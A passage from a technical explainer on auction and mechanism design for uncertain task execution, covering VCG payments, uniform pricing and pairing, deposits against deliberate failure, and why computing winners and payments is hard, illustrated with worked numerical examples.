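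Provider 2 could avoid this loss by claiming a cost of 10. The customer would leave it out, and its payoff would be 0. The lie would make the outcome worse because the customer would rely entirely on a provider that cannot succeed. Welfare would be −5, compared with an average of −2 if only provider 2 were honest and 3 if both were.

Provider 1 has no reason to tell this lie if provider 2 is honest, because the lie costs it 5 on average. But a provider that sincerely overestimates itself would do the same damage, so provider 2 has to trust the others' judgement as well as their honesty. Porter and colleagues' mechanism for a single job avoids this problem because only one contractor works.

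A better payment rule would not solve the problem in general. Porter and colleagues prove that, when some tasks can start only after others have succeeded, no mechanism can always choose the best plan, make honesty a dominant strategy and ensure that no honest participant expects a loss. Suppose Ben can either do a job alone or finish one that Ana starts. His preference may depend on Ana's true chance of success, but the mechanism has to choose a plan using only the chance she reports.

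The averages in the proof also depend on how people value risk. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2015) shows that payment by result is ex-post incentive compatible for all possible reports if and only if everyone's values are multilinear in the chances of success. Multilinear means that, with the others' chances held fixed, a plan's value is the average of its value if one person succeeds and its value if that person fails, weighted by that person's chance of success.

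Suppose a cautious customer values certain success at 10 but an even chance of it at only 2.5. The only provider has a cost of 3 and an even chance of success, so it is best to hire no one. If the provider claims to be certain of success, the customer hires it and pays 10 for success and nothing for failure. The provider then receives 5 on average, which is 2 more than its cost, so it gains 2 by lying.

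### Smaller losses, or none

The losses shrink if the customer can observe what each provider spent. For this case, Porter and colleagues propose repaying each provider's cost and adding a small share of the resulting welfare. With a share of 10%, each provider in the example gets a bonus of 0.5 if provider 1 succeeds and 0 if only provider 2 succeeds. If both fail, each pays 1. The worst loss falls from 14 to 1, and the average bonus is 0.43. The customer keeps 3.44 on average instead of 2.7.

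A smaller share reduces the possible loss further, but it also weakens the reason to be honest. With a 10% share, provider 1 loses only 0.03 on average by claiming to be certain of success. The provider's bills also may not show all the costs to be repaid. Stein and colleagues point out that a provider's cost can include the value of other work it turned down, which a customer may have no way to check.

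When the chances of success are public and only the costs are private, a rule that Stein and colleagues call uniform pricing removes the loss completely. The customer announces a number k, considers only the k providers with the lowest reported costs, and pays each one it uses the next-lowest reported cost. Suppose a third provider has a cost of 6 and k is 2. The customer plans as if providers 1 and 2 each cost 6, which leads to the same plan as before. Each of the two gains 1 if it works, whether or not it succeeds, and 0 if it stays idle. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a provider's report affects only whether it is among the k candidates, not the price it receives.

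Uniform pricing is therefore post-execution individually rational, but it can miss the best plan because it chooses candidates by cost alone and may exclude an expensive but very reliable provider. In Stein and colleagues' simulations, it reached about 94% of the best possible welfare when the customer knew enough about likely costs to choose k well. Uniform pricing also requires the providers' chances of success to be public. Otherwise, a provider that earns 1 whenever the customer calls on it, even if it fails, would gain by exaggerating its chance of success so that it is called on first.

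### Failing on purpose

So far the providers have tried to do their tasks and failed by accident. Porter and colleagues argue that most of their mechanisms also deter providers from skipping work on purpose, because a provider's utility rises and falls with total welfare, and the plan would not have included a task if skipping it raised welfare. They could not extend this argument to tasks that depend on one another.

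Zhang and de Weerdt give an example of that case in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*. One participant, here called Ana, has a goal worth 10 to her. To reach it, she must first do a step that costs her 8, and then Ben must do one that costs him 1. Under ordinary VCG, Ana pays 1 and Ben receives 2, so each gains 1. If Ben takes the money and skips his step, he gains 2 and Ana loses 9.

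*Creating incentives to prevent execution failures*, a related paper by the same researchers, explains that the timing of the payments cannot solve this alone. Ben can leave with his 2 if the payments come first, and Ana can leave without paying her 1 if they come last. The paper therefore proposes taking deposits from everyone before the work starts.

Payment by result would charge Ben 8 for skipping his step, which would remove his reason to skip it. If he skipped it anyway, Ana would still lose the 8 she had spent. Zhang and de Weerdt add compensation. When their mechanism detects that someone has failed to do their part, it charges that person at least the most they could have gained and repays the others' costs. Ana gets her 8 back and breaks even. If nobody fails, the ordinary VCG payments apply.

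With compensation, an honest participant never ends up with a loss, whatever the others do. Provider 2 lacked this protection when provider 1 falsely claimed a chance of 0.9. But honesty is still a participant's best strategy only if the others are honest too. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that, when people can fail on purpose, no mechanism that always chooses the best plan can make honesty a dominant strategy, even if the mechanism can detect who failed.

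Compensation works in Zhang and de Weerdt's setting because anyone who tries succeeds, so a failure proves that someone cheated. But provider 1 fails one time in ten even when honest, and would have to pay the penalty for each failure. Zhang and de Weerdt note that an accidental failure looks the same as a deliberate one, and they leave open whether any mechanism can deal with both.

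## Which auctions with several stages guarantee that nobody ends with a loss?

Several auctions, including uniform pricing, guarantee that no honest provider ends with a loss, as long as the customer already knows each provider's chance of success. In these auctions, the customer pays a provider only after calling on it, and pays at least the reported cost whether or not the provider succeeds. An idle provider therefore breaks even, and an honest provider that works at least breaks even. If the chances of success are private too, honest providers generally have to bear some risk.

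The payments must also give providers a reason to report their true costs. If the customer paid each provider its own reported cost, every provider would exaggerate it. A price that doesn't depend on the provider's report prevents this, but the report can still affect how likely the customer is to call. For example, a back-up provider with a cost of 6 that receives a fixed 9 per call gains 3 each time, so it would report a lower cost if that made the customer call it first.

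### Uniform pricing, pairing and halving

Uniform pricing avoids this because the customer plans as if the k cheapest providers all cost the same, so none of them can get a better place in the plan by reporting a lower cost. If providers A, B, C and D have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 6, and k is 2, then A and B become the candidates. Each receives 5, the next-lowest cost, if the customer calls on it.

Stein and colleagues prove that this makes honest reporting a dominant strategy and rules out losses. For a provider with cost c, let t be the kth lowest report among the others. Any report below t makes the provider a candidate, who is paid t if called. How far below t it reports affects neither that price nor its chance q of being called, so it expects to gain q(t − c) as a candidate and zero otherwise. If c is below t, an honest report makes it a candidate, and no other report pays more. If c is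 above t, an honest report leaves it out, and a report below t would make it lose money whenever it worked. An honest candidate therefore never ends with a loss, because its cost is at most t and it gains t − c if it works and zero if it doesn't.

With pairing, the customer does not need to choose k. The customer pairs the providers at random, and the cheaper one in each pair becomes a candidate, with its partner's reported cost as its price. If the customer pairs A with C and B with D, A receives 5 and B receives 6 when called. The same proof applies, with the partner's report as t, because the pairing does not depend on the reports.

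Halving, a variant of pairing, puts half of the providers into one group at random and pairs the rest. The cheapest provider in the group becomes a candidate, with the group's second-lowest cost as its price. With four providers, this is the same as pairing. With eight, halving produces three candidates and pairing produces four, but the larger group makes a low-priced candidate more likely.

Both the choice of candidates and the use of prices in place of costs can reduce welfare. Suppose the task is worth 14, each provider succeeds half the time, and there is time for two attempts in sequence. The best plan is to call on A and, if A fails, on B, which gives an expected welfare of 14 × 0.75 − 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 7.

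| Mechanism | Candidates and prices | Plan | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing, k = 2 | A at 5, B at 5 | Either one first | 7 or 6.5 |
| Pairing A with C, B with D | A at 5, B at 6 | A, then B | 7 |
| Pairing A with D, B with C | A at 6, B at 5 | B, then A | 6.5 |
| Pairing A with B, C with D | A at 3, C at 6 | A, then C | 6 |

The three pairings are equally likely, so pairing reaches 6.5 on average, or 93% of the best welfare.

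Stein and colleagues measured the loss in simulations with random costs and speeds, for low- and high-value tasks with short and long deadlines. The table gives the average losses as percentages of the welfare that a fully informed customer could achieve.

| Mechanism | Social welfare | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing, best k | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Pairing | 86.6% | 76.7% |
| Halving | 88.2% | 77.3% |
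| Execution-contingent VCG | 100% | 85.6% |

Gerding and colleagues give a range of 84 to 86% for an earlier set of such mechanisms when the customer knows nothing about the likely costs. The choice of k matters a great deal. A k of 3 was best in one simulated setting, where it gave the customer 83% of the best possible result, but it gave only 58% in another.

In return for the lost welfare, the customer gets an easier calculation, because setting the prices only requires sorting or pairing the reports. Honesty also remains a dominant strategy if the customer uses a quick method that does not find the best plan for the candidates, because a candidate's own report does not enter that calculation.

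### The best plan without losses

*Mechanism for Robust Procurements* (Zhang and Verwer, 2012) presents an auction for public contracts that always chooses the plan with the highest welfare and makes honesty a dominant strategy. It is also post-execution individually rational, meaning that honest providers do not end with a loss once the project has been carried out. A second 2012 version of the paper describes the mechanism as multi-stage, with redundancy built into the plan so that a project does not depend on a single contractor.

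Zhang and Verwer show that the planning problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The three guarantees can still hold, because they require the exact best plan, however long it takes to find. Zhang and Verwer find this plan with a backtracking search that skips groups of plans that cannot include it.

The guarantees depend on which information is private. Stein and colleagues note that when one participant's private information affects what others gain, no mechanism can in general both always choose the best plan and make honesty a dominant strategy. A participant's chance of success affects what others gain, but its costs do not, so the conflict disappears when those chances are public.

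When the chances are public, a small change to VCG gives all three guarantees. In the earlier two-provider example, VCG paid 0.8 in advance to provider 2 to act as a back-up, and the customer called on it one time in ten. If the customer instead pays 8 only when it calls on provider 2, the average payment is still 0.8, but provider 2 gains 3 if it works, instead of losing 4.2, and ends with 0 if it stays idle.

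The same change works for any provider in the plan. If the provider has probability q of getting a call, its price per call, t, is its VCG payment divided by q. Its average utility is then the same as under VCG for every report it could make, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. An honest provider's average utility, q(t − c), equals its marginal contribution, which is at least zero. So t is at least c, and the provider cannot lose money on a call. The loss in the original example therefore came from paying in advance, and the customer could have avoided it without changing the plan or the average payments.

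The customer bears the risk instead of the providers. It pays 6.3 if provider 1 succeeds and 14.3 if it has to call on both. It still gains 2.7 on average, but it loses 4.3 if only provider 2 succeeds and 14.3 if both fail.

Zhang and Verwer compared their auction with a simulation of current practice in public procurement, in which the buyer chooses contractors one at a time and pays them what they bid. Their auction achieved higher welfare except when some cheap and reliable contractors could finish in time, because a simple choice was then already good enough. It also cost the buyer less when there were many potential contractors and the constraints on the project were tight.

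### When the chances of success are private

If the customer can check neither costs nor chances of success, protecting every honest provider from loss conflicts with keeping providers honest. Suppose an auction would call on a reliable provider with a cost of 5 and guarantees it a payment of at least 5, even if it fails. A provider with a cost of 3 and no chance of success could then pretend to be the reliable one and gain at least 2 on each call. To keep it honest, the customer would have to pay it at least as much as it would gain by lying, just for admitting that it cannot succeed.

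Conitzer and Vidali (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Scheduling with Uncertain Execution Time*, study a case in which several machines can work on one job. Each machine's owner knows only how likely the machine is to finish after each number of hours, and every hour of running costs the owner 1. The scheduler can stop one machine and start another at any time. They assume that a machine's chance of finishing in the next hour never rises as it runs. The best schedule then always uses the machine with the highest such chance.

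Conitzer and Vidali show that if VCG payments are fixed before the work starts, an owner can exaggerate the machine's speed, as in the earlier examples, or accept the payment and never run the machine. Provider 2 could likewise collect a flat 8 per call without attempting the task, so the customer would have to check that it makes the attempt.

The mechanism that Conitzer and Vidali prefer pays only the owner of the machine that finishes the job. The payment is the average number of hours that the other machines would have needed to finish it from that point. Suppose machine X finishes with probability 0.5 in its first hour and 0.1 in any later hour, while machine Y finishes with probability 0.2 in every hour. The best schedule runs X for an hour and then Y until the job is done.

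If X finishes in that first hour, its owner receives 5, because Y would have needed five hours on average, and gains 4 after the cost of 1. If X does not finish, its owner receives nothing and loses 1. The average gain is 1.5, which is also the average time X saves, since the job takes 3.5 hours on average with X and 5 without it.

Y's owner receives 10 for finishing, because X would have needed ten more hours on average. If Y has to run, it needs five hours on average, but more than one time in ten it needs over ten hours and its owner loses money. Honest reporting and real effort are still each owner's best strategy if the others are honest, but the mechanism does not protect honest owners from losses.

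### Auctions that collect reports twice

Participants can also be uncertain about their own values and learn them only after the organiser has made some decisions. Ieong, So and Sundararajan, in *Stochastic Mechanism Design*, study an organiser who can build something now or wait for better information and pay more. Each person reports how likely different values are in the first stage, then learns and reports the actual value in the second.

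Suppose Ida may need a cable connection next year. Building it costs 4 now or 8 next year, and it will be worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Building now gives an expected welfare of 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2, compared with 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2 for waiting. In the simplest version of the mechanism, Ida pays the 4 now. Her expected gain is 2, but with probability 0.4 she loses 4.

The organiser could instead charge Ida only if she uses the cable, at a price of 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.67. Her average payment would stay the same and she could never lose. But her probability of needing the cable is private, and she could reduce the price to about 4.04 by claiming a probability of 0.99. So paying by use protects Ida only if the organiser can check that probability, just as paying per call works only if the chances of success are public.

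Ieong and colleagues prove that their payments make honesty each person's best choice at each stage, given what that person knows at that point and provided the others are honest. In the second stage, honesty is best whatever the others report. They also prove that honesty about the first-stage probabilities cannot in general remain best for someone who already knows what the second stage will reveal. If Ida already knew that she would not need the cable, she would say so to avoid the 4.

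Honesty in the first stage cannot be a dominant strategy either if the organiser never pays anyone and honest people never expect to lose from either stage. Ieong and colleagues prove this with two people and a shared good that costs twice as much to build later. Suppose Karl first says that he will probably value the good very little, then reports a value high enough to cover the later cost by itself. The organiser builds the good, and Ida can use it without paying in the second stage. If Ida expects this, she does better to hide her high expected value in the first stage.

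Su, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, consider drivers who reserve charging sessions a day ahead and may swap them once they know their plans. If the station treats each reservation as the driver's property and then runs VCG, it can lose money, because VCG requires a subsidy for a swap as for any other trade. Suppose Karl's session is now worth only 4 to him and 7 to Nora. Nora pays 4 and Karl receives 7, so the station has to add 3, which may be more than it earned from the reservation.

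Su and colleagues prove that no mechanism can have certain combinations of the properties they want, and propose posted prices for the second day. The station announces prices that do not depend on the drivers' bids, so nobody can gain by misreporting a value. They say this mechanism gives up only efficiency. If the price of Karl's session is 8, Nora does not buy it, although she values it more than he does. To reduce this inefficiency, they suggest running a VCG auction for the reservations and using its results to set the second day's prices. The outcome is then nearly efficient if the drivers' values change little overnight.

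The honesty guarantee covers only the second day's bids, because Su and colleagues take the reservations and their prices as given. A driver can always keep a reserved session at no extra charge, but someone who paid 6 for a session that is now worth 2 would still be 4 worse off. Su and colleagues therefore list this guarantee separately from individual rationality, which requires that a driver's final value cover the payments from both days.

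### A payment that maximises the customer's gain

Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents*, return to tasks with public chances and private costs. They use contingent plans like the one in the example, but aim to maximise the customer's expected gain. The customer knows how likely different costs are for each provider, but not the actual costs.

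Auctions for such work often pay a winner the highest cost it could have reported and still won. This threshold payment suits auctions in which a provider either wins or does not. In a contingent plan, a provider that reports a higher cost may only move from first place to back-up. Farhadi and colleagues therefore give less weight to the part of the price range in which the customer would be less likely to call. If q(x) is the provider's chance of getting a call when it reports a cost of x, and m is the highest possible cost, a provider that reports b receives

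b + (1/q(b)) × ∫ q(x) dx, with x running from b to m

each time the customer calls on it. This weighted threshold payment is never less than the reported cost, so an honest provider cannot lose money on a call.

Apply the formula to the plan with the highest welfare in the earlier example, and suppose costs can be as high as 10. Provider 1 is first in the plan if it reports a cost below 5.625. Between 5.625 and 9 it becomes provider 2's back-up, with a 0.2 chance of a call. Above 9 the customer does not use it at all. With a reported cost of 5, it receives

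5 + 0.625 + 0.2 × 3.375 = 6.3

which is exactly its VCG payment. Provider 2 remains the back-up until its reported cost reaches 8, so it receives 5 + 3 = 8 per call. Both figures match the VCG payments divided by the chance of a call. The ordinary threshold payment would give provider 1 a price of 9. This would cost the customer more and also reward a false report, because a provider 1 with a true cost of 6 could claim a cost of 5, move into first place and still receive 9.

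To maximise the customer's gain, Farhadi and colleagues also change the plan. The customer adds to each reported cost an estimate of the extra payment needed to keep providers honest, and plans as if the sum were the true cost. If every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely, this doubles each reported cost. Both providers then appear to cost 10 for a task worth 10, so the customer hires neither and gives up the expected welfare of 4.3. Lower payments in other cases more than make up for such losses.

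The option to hire gradually can reduce payments even when the customer ends up hiring everyone at once. In one of Farhadi and colleagues' examples, a task is worth 4 and each of two providers has a cost between 0 and 1. If the customer can hire only at the start, it hires both when their reported costs are at most 0.465, and pays each 0.465. If it can hire the second provider later, it hires both at once only when both reports are at most 0.27, and pays each about 0.414. A provider that reports more than 0.27 risks becoming the back-up, which has a 0.74 chance of being called. This weakens its reason to exaggerate its cost, so the customer can pay it less and still get an honest report.

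In the 2021 paper, Farhadi and colleagues list VCG's variants, including Zhang and Verwer's, and describe a lack of ex-post individual rationality as a drawback of VCG-based mechanisms, meaning that a provider may regret taking part when the customer calls on it. Zhang and Verwer's mechanism does not have this drawback, and the example above shows that paying per call removes it from ordinary VCG when the chances are public. In *Optimal and Efficient Auctions for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents*, Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2023) no longer mention the drawback and instead criticise VCG payments for requiring the exact best plan. They also strengthen the honesty guarantee from the 2021 definition, under which honesty is best on average over the other providers' costs, to a dominant strategy. They add a second auction that maximises welfare and has the same protection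 against losses.

In the 2021 simulations, performance was 59% better than with the best existing auction, success probabilities were up to 79% higher and hiring costs were up to 11% lower. In the 2023 simulations, contingent planning raised the customer's gain by up to 120% and welfare by up to 123%. Farhadi and colleagues also found that pairing could lose as much as 58% of the best possible welfare, and that a faster version of their welfare-maximising auction beat pairing by up to 137%. These two figures are consistent, because a mechanism that reaches 42% of the best welfare can be improved on by about 138%. But both describe extreme cases. In Stein and colleagues' simulations, pairing reached 87% of the best welfare on average, which leaves room for an improvement of only about 15%.

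The faster versions of both auctions cut computing time by 99% and reduced the result by less than 1%. They can use a nearly optimal plan because the weighted threshold payment keeps providers honest under any planning method in which reporting a lower cost never reduces a provider's chance of a call.

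## Why is the VCG outcome hard to compute?

VCG can be hard to run because finding the best allocation can take too long, the payments require another search for each winner, and a bidder's full report can be too long to write down. These problems don't arise in the auction of x and y, where anyone can compare the three bids by hand. With 500 bids, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of winning bids, a 151-digit number, so the organiser cannot check them one by one.

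### Choosing the winners

Winner determination is the problem of finding the allocation with the highest reported welfare. If each bidder wants one bundle of items, it is the same as weighted set packing, a standard problem in computer science, which means choosing non-overlapping sets from a list so that their total weight is as large as possible. In an auction, the sets are the bundles and the weights are the bids.

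The same method works for bidders who want only one of several items. If Ida bids 5 for x or 7 for y but does not want both, the organiser can add the same imaginary item to both of her bids. Only one bid can win the imaginary item, so Ida cannot win both x and y.

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, give a short proof that winner determination is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A dinner party illustrates the idea. Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, Dan with Eva, and Eva with Ana. The host wants the largest group of guests with no quarrel among them.

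Each quarrel can be treated as an item for sale, and each person as a bidder who offers 1 for their two quarrels together. Ana and Ben both need the item for their quarrel, so they cannot both win. Any set of winners is therefore a peaceful group, and the highest possible welfare is the size of the largest such group, which is 2 here. A method that quickly found the best outcome of every auction would also quickly find the largest peaceful group among any number of people, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

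Simple bids do not make the problem easy, since every bidder in this auction wants a single bundle and bids the same amount. Bidders who want a single bundle exist in practice. Lehmann and colleagues cite a sale of timber rights in New Zealand in which most bidders wanted all the locations in one area.

### How close a fast method can get

Lehmann and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee an allocation close to the best one. The computer scientist Johan Håstad had proved that, for large problems of the dinner-party kind, any fast method may find a group of only a few people when the best group includes nearly all n. Each quarrel corresponds to an item, and n people can have almost n²/2 quarrels, so n is roughly the square root of the number of items. No fast method can therefore guarantee an allocation within a factor much smaller than that square root, which is about 10 for 100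 items. The result assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even using random choices.

A simple method reaches this limit. It ranks the bids by price divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle, then goes down the list and accepts each bid that shares no items with those already accepted. Three cases with 100 items show why the square root works better than more obvious rankings.

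| Ranking | Bids that mislead it | Welfare found | Best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alone | 1.01 for all 100 items, against 1 for each single item | 1.01 | 100 |
| Price per item | 1.01 for one item, against 100 for all of them | 1.01 | 100 |
| Price divided by square root of size | 10 for all 100 items, against 0.99 for each single item | 10 | 99 |

In the auction of x and y, bidder A's offer of 10 for two items scores 10/√2 ≈ 7.07, which ranks it above C's offer of 7 for one. The method gives both items to A, for a welfare of 10 when 13 was possible. VCG cannot simply use such a method, because bidders may then gain by lying.

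### What more bidders change

Adding bidders does not by itself make winner determination hard, though it lengthens the list of bids and can add winners whose payments the organiser must calculate. In an auction with 10 items, the organiser can consider the bidders one at a time and record, for each of the 1,024 possible bundles, the highest welfare that the bidders so far could get from it. To add a bidder, the organiser tries every way to split each bundle between the new bidder and the earlier ones. This takes 59,049 comparisons however many bidders came before, so doubling the number of bidders only doubles the work.

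The problem is also easy when there are few bidders and each wants one bundle. With 10 such bidders, there are only 1,024 possible sets of winners, even if the auction has thousands of items. Lehmann and colleagues' proof of hardness therefore requires the numbers of items and bidders to grow together.

The difficulty comes from how the bundles overlap. If no two bundles overlap, every bid wins. If each bidder wants one bundle of at most two items, choosing the winners is a pairing problem that fast exact methods can solve, but it becomes NP-hard again when bundles can contain three items. Choosing the winners is also easy if the items are hours on a machine and each bidder wants a single unbroken stretch. Lehmann and colleagues doubted that real auctions would meet such restrictions.

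### How long an exact search takes

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. Organisers usually solve winner determination with an integer-programming solver, a general program for problems with yes-or-no choices. The solver first allows bids to win in part, which makes the problem easy, and then uses the answer to limit its search.

Suppose three bidders each offer 10, one for x and y, one for y and z, and one for x and z. Any two bids share an item, so only one can win, and the best welfare is 10. If bids could win in part, accepting half of each would give a total of 15, so the solver starts with 15 as an upper bound. It then splits the problem in two. If the first bid wins, the other two lose, and the total is 10. If the first bid loses, the other two compete for z, and the total is at most 10 even with partial wins. Neither branch can exceed 10, so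 an allocation worth 10 is optimal.

*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) describes finding the best allocation as generally routine for modern solvers. In *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kang (2026) timed a several-year-old version of the commercial solver Gurobi on a standard set of computer-generated auctions. It found the best allocation in about 1 second for 256 items and 1,000 bids, and in 4.5 seconds for 512 items and 2,000 bids. When Kang stopped it after about 10 milliseconds, its allocations were about 20% below the best at both sizes. Neural networks did not beat Gurobi, and on smaller auctions of the same type, the best network fell 45% short.

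Tests on generated bids do not show how long a solver would take on an unusually hard auction. Kang built auctions to be hard for a simple method that accepts the highest bids first. In one, the method accepts a bid of 100 that blocks three bids of 40, so it gets 100 instead of 120. Its average loss ranged from 4% to 59% across six families of such auctions. These auctions are not necessarily hard for an exact solver.

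To find the best plan for uncertain work, the customer has to choose an order as well as a set of providers. There are five such plans with two providers, including hiring nobody, and 1.3 billion with 12. An example from Stein and colleagues shows that a simple rule for the order does not work. A task is worth 100, and the customer can use a slow provider that costs 0.2 and a fast one that costs 5. With a deadline of 1.5 hours, the best plan starts with the slow provider and adds the fast one after 0.75 hours. With a deadline of 1 hour, it starts with the fast provider and adds the slow one near the end.

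Stein and colleagues reduce the search with a method called branch and bound. It builds plans by adding one provider at a time, and drops a partial plan as soon as no way of completing it could beat the best plan found so far. Suppose the task is worth 10 and one provider costs 9. Any plan that starts with that provider is worth at most 1, so if a plan using only another provider is worth more than 1, the customer can drop them all. With 12 providers, that removes more than 108 million orderings at once.

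In less obvious cases, the method finds an upper limit by adding an imaginary provider to the partial plan. This provider costs as little as the cheapest one left and is as likely to succeed as all the remaining providers working at once, so no real addition to the plan can do better.

| Providers | Trying every ordering | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 billion orderings, 3.3 hours | 69,200 orderings on average, just over 2 seconds |
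| 18–23 | Over 20 billion years at the upper end | Minutes |
| More than about 25 | Hopeless | Quickly becomes infeasible |

The times in the first two rows come from Stein and colleagues' tests on a laptop, and the limit of about 25 comes from Gerding and colleagues. Current computers are faster, but this helps little because the number of orderings grows so quickly. In the time the laptop took to try every ordering of 12 providers, a computer 100 times as fast could try every ordering of only 13.

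The computing times that Stein and colleagues measured are better evidence that the problem is hard than their theoretical argument, which is weak. They argue that the problem is hard because it is a special case of the restless bandit problem, a general scheduling problem believed to be harder than NP-complete problems, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy.

### Calculating the payments

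As in the auction of x and y, computing each winner's pivot payment requires another search, but no search is needed for losing bidders because they pay nothing. If 100 bidders win and each search takes 4.5 seconds, computing the payments takes another 7.5 minutes. The searches are independent, so 100 computers could do them all in 4.5 seconds.

These searches also have to be exact. Suppose the other participants could reach a total welfare of 1,000 without a certain winner and get 990 with that winner present. The winner should pay the difference, 10. If the search without the winner finds only 980, 2% below the optimum, the payment becomes −10, and the organiser pays the winner.

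Even when each search for the best allocation is easy, the number of searches can matter. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) considers electricity users who have agreed to let the grid cut their supply and could trade these cuts with one another. Finding the best allocation means solving a linear program, which computers do quickly. But VCG needs one solution for the whole market and another for each user, every time the grid is short of power. The paper uses VCG only as a benchmark and mentions both this computing burden and the possible need for a subsidy.

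Repeated searches are especially awkward for buyers of computing services. Gerding and colleagues point out that these customers often have little computing power of their own.

### When exact payments are easy

The assignment problem, in which each bidder wants at most one item, is one of the easy cases. Suppose three people bid for two flats, x and y.

| Bidder | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
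| Ida | 9 | 6 |
| Karl | 8 | 3 |
| Nora | 4 | 4 |

The best allocation gives x to Karl and y to Ida, for a total welfare of 14. Giving x to Ida, who values it most, would leave y for Nora and reach only 13. Fast exact methods for this problem have existed for decades. The VCG payments are 7 for Karl and 4 for Ida, which are also the lowest prices at which no two people want the same flat. At these prices, Karl prefers x, Ida is equally happy with either flat, and Nora gains nothing from either. The organiser can therefore find both payments by computing one set of prices, without a separate search for each winner.

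A wider class of preferences, gross substitutes, also makes winner determination easy. Under gross substitutes, a higher price for one item never makes a bidder give up another item whose price has not changed. Bidder A in the auction of x and y violates this condition. A values the pair at 10, so it wants both items when each costs 4. If the price of y rises to 7, the pair costs 11 and A no longer wants x, although x still costs 4.

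When every bidder's preferences satisfy the condition, the organiser can find the best allocation by raising prices in small steps until nobody competes for the same item, but the final prices may be higher than the VCG payments. Suppose Ida values one of two identical flats at 10 and both at 18, while Karl wants only one and values it at 5. Each flat must cost at least 5 to keep Karl away, so Ida would pay 10 for both. Under VCG she pays 5, the value Karl loses by not getting a flat. So the organiser may still need to calculate each winner's VCG payment separately, but each calculation is quick.

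Finding the cheapest route through a network is also easy. Suppose each link has a different owner, who alone knows its cost, and a customer wants to send data from X to Y. The links cost 2 for X–P, 1 for P–Q, 3 for Q–Y, 5 for X–Q and 5 for P–Y. The cheapest route is X–P–Q–Y, which costs 6. Each owner on this route receives the cost of the cheapest route without its link, minus what the cheapest route would cost if its link were free.

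| Link | Cost | Cheapest route without it | Cheapest route if it were free | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X–P | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| P–Q | 1 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Q–Y | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The direct method calculates a new cheapest route for every link in the table. Hershberger and Suri, in *Vickrey Prices and Shortest Paths*, avoid this by looking at the links that are not on the route. The detour through X–Q costs 5 + 3 = 8 and bypasses X–P and P–Q. The detour through P–Y costs 2 + 5 = 7 and bypasses P–Q and Q–Y. For each link on the route, the figure in the third column is the cost of the cheapest detour that bypasses it.

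In a large network, the distances from X and from Y to every point give the cost of all the detours. The method then moves along the route once, adding each detour to a sorted list where the detour leaves the route and removing it where the detour rejoins. For a network with n points and m links, the whole calculation takes time proportional to m + n log n, about the same as finding the cheapest route. The direct method can take up to n times as long.

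In 2001, Hershberger and Suri presented their method as working for networks with one-way links as well. They published *Erratum to Vickrey Pricing and Shortest Paths* the next year (Hershberger and Suri 2002), and later researchers state the result only for two-way links. The method also assumes that owners bid on each link separately. If an owner can bid on bundles of links, choosing the winners becomes NP-complete again.

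Recent work has found fast ways to compute exact payments in other settings. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) design an auction for users who want an AI model to answer their requests sooner. A request is worth its full bid at the front of the queue and nothing at the back, and its value falls evenly in between. Suppose three users bid 9, 6 and 1 for one request each. The best order runs from the highest bid to the lowest and gives a welfare of 9 + 3 + 0 = 12.

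Without the first user's bid, the other two would each move up one place and gain half their own bid. The first user therefore pays (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5. The second pays 1/2, and the third pays nothing. Each payment is half the sum of the bids further back, so the organiser can calculate all of them in one pass from the back of the queue by keeping a running total.

The actual auction is more complicated because the system saves work by grouping requests that begin with the same text. Harris and colleagues prove that the best order ranks these groups by average bid. If one user's bid falls to zero, only the groups that contain that user's request can move back, and a quick search finds the groups that overtake them. Listing the best order without each user would take time that grows with the square of the number of requests. But the payments require only the welfare of each order, and Harris and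 colleagues can calculate all of these values in time that grows little faster than the size of the input.

Each user's requests stay in the queue with a bid of zero instead of being removed. Removing a request could change which orders are possible, just as the tenant's departure changed the options for the building, and the provider would then have to pay some users.

*Otter* (2026) describes a similar result for an automated market in digital tokens. Users state the lowest price they would accept and how much they can sell. The method sorts them by price, finds the point where further sales are no longer worthwhile, and calculates every user's payment in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of users. In both auctions, the participants form a sorted list, so removing one of them changes the result in a predictable way. Overlapping bundles generally have no such order.

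### The length of a full report

Unlimited computing power would not shorten the reports that bidders must submit. VCG assumes that bidders can report a value for every outcome. In an auction of m items, a bidder may value each bundle differently, so a full report contains 2ᵐ − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for 10 items, more than a million for 20, and more than a billion for 30. At one number per second, a bidder would need 34 years to write down the report for 30 items. The bidder would also have to work out what each bundle is worth.

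If bidders reported a value for every bundle, winner determination would be easier relative to the length of the input. For 20 items, the method that adds bidders one at a time takes about 3.5 billion comparisons per bidder, which a computer can do in seconds or minutes. But the organiser would first have to collect a million numbers from each bidder. Real auctions therefore use shorter reports in which bidders name only some bundles, and the bids in even a short list can overlap in very complicated ways.

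Short reports need a rule for the bundles that a bidder does not mention. Suppose Ida bids 5 for x and 7 for y. If the organiser can accept both bids, they imply that the pair is worth 12 to her, but if it can accept only one, they imply 7. A bidder for 20 items who values each bundle at the sum of its parts needs only 20 bids under the first rule but more than a million under the second. However, the first rule cannot describe a bidder who wants only one of two flats, unless the organiser lets her add the same imaginary item to both bids so that only one can win.

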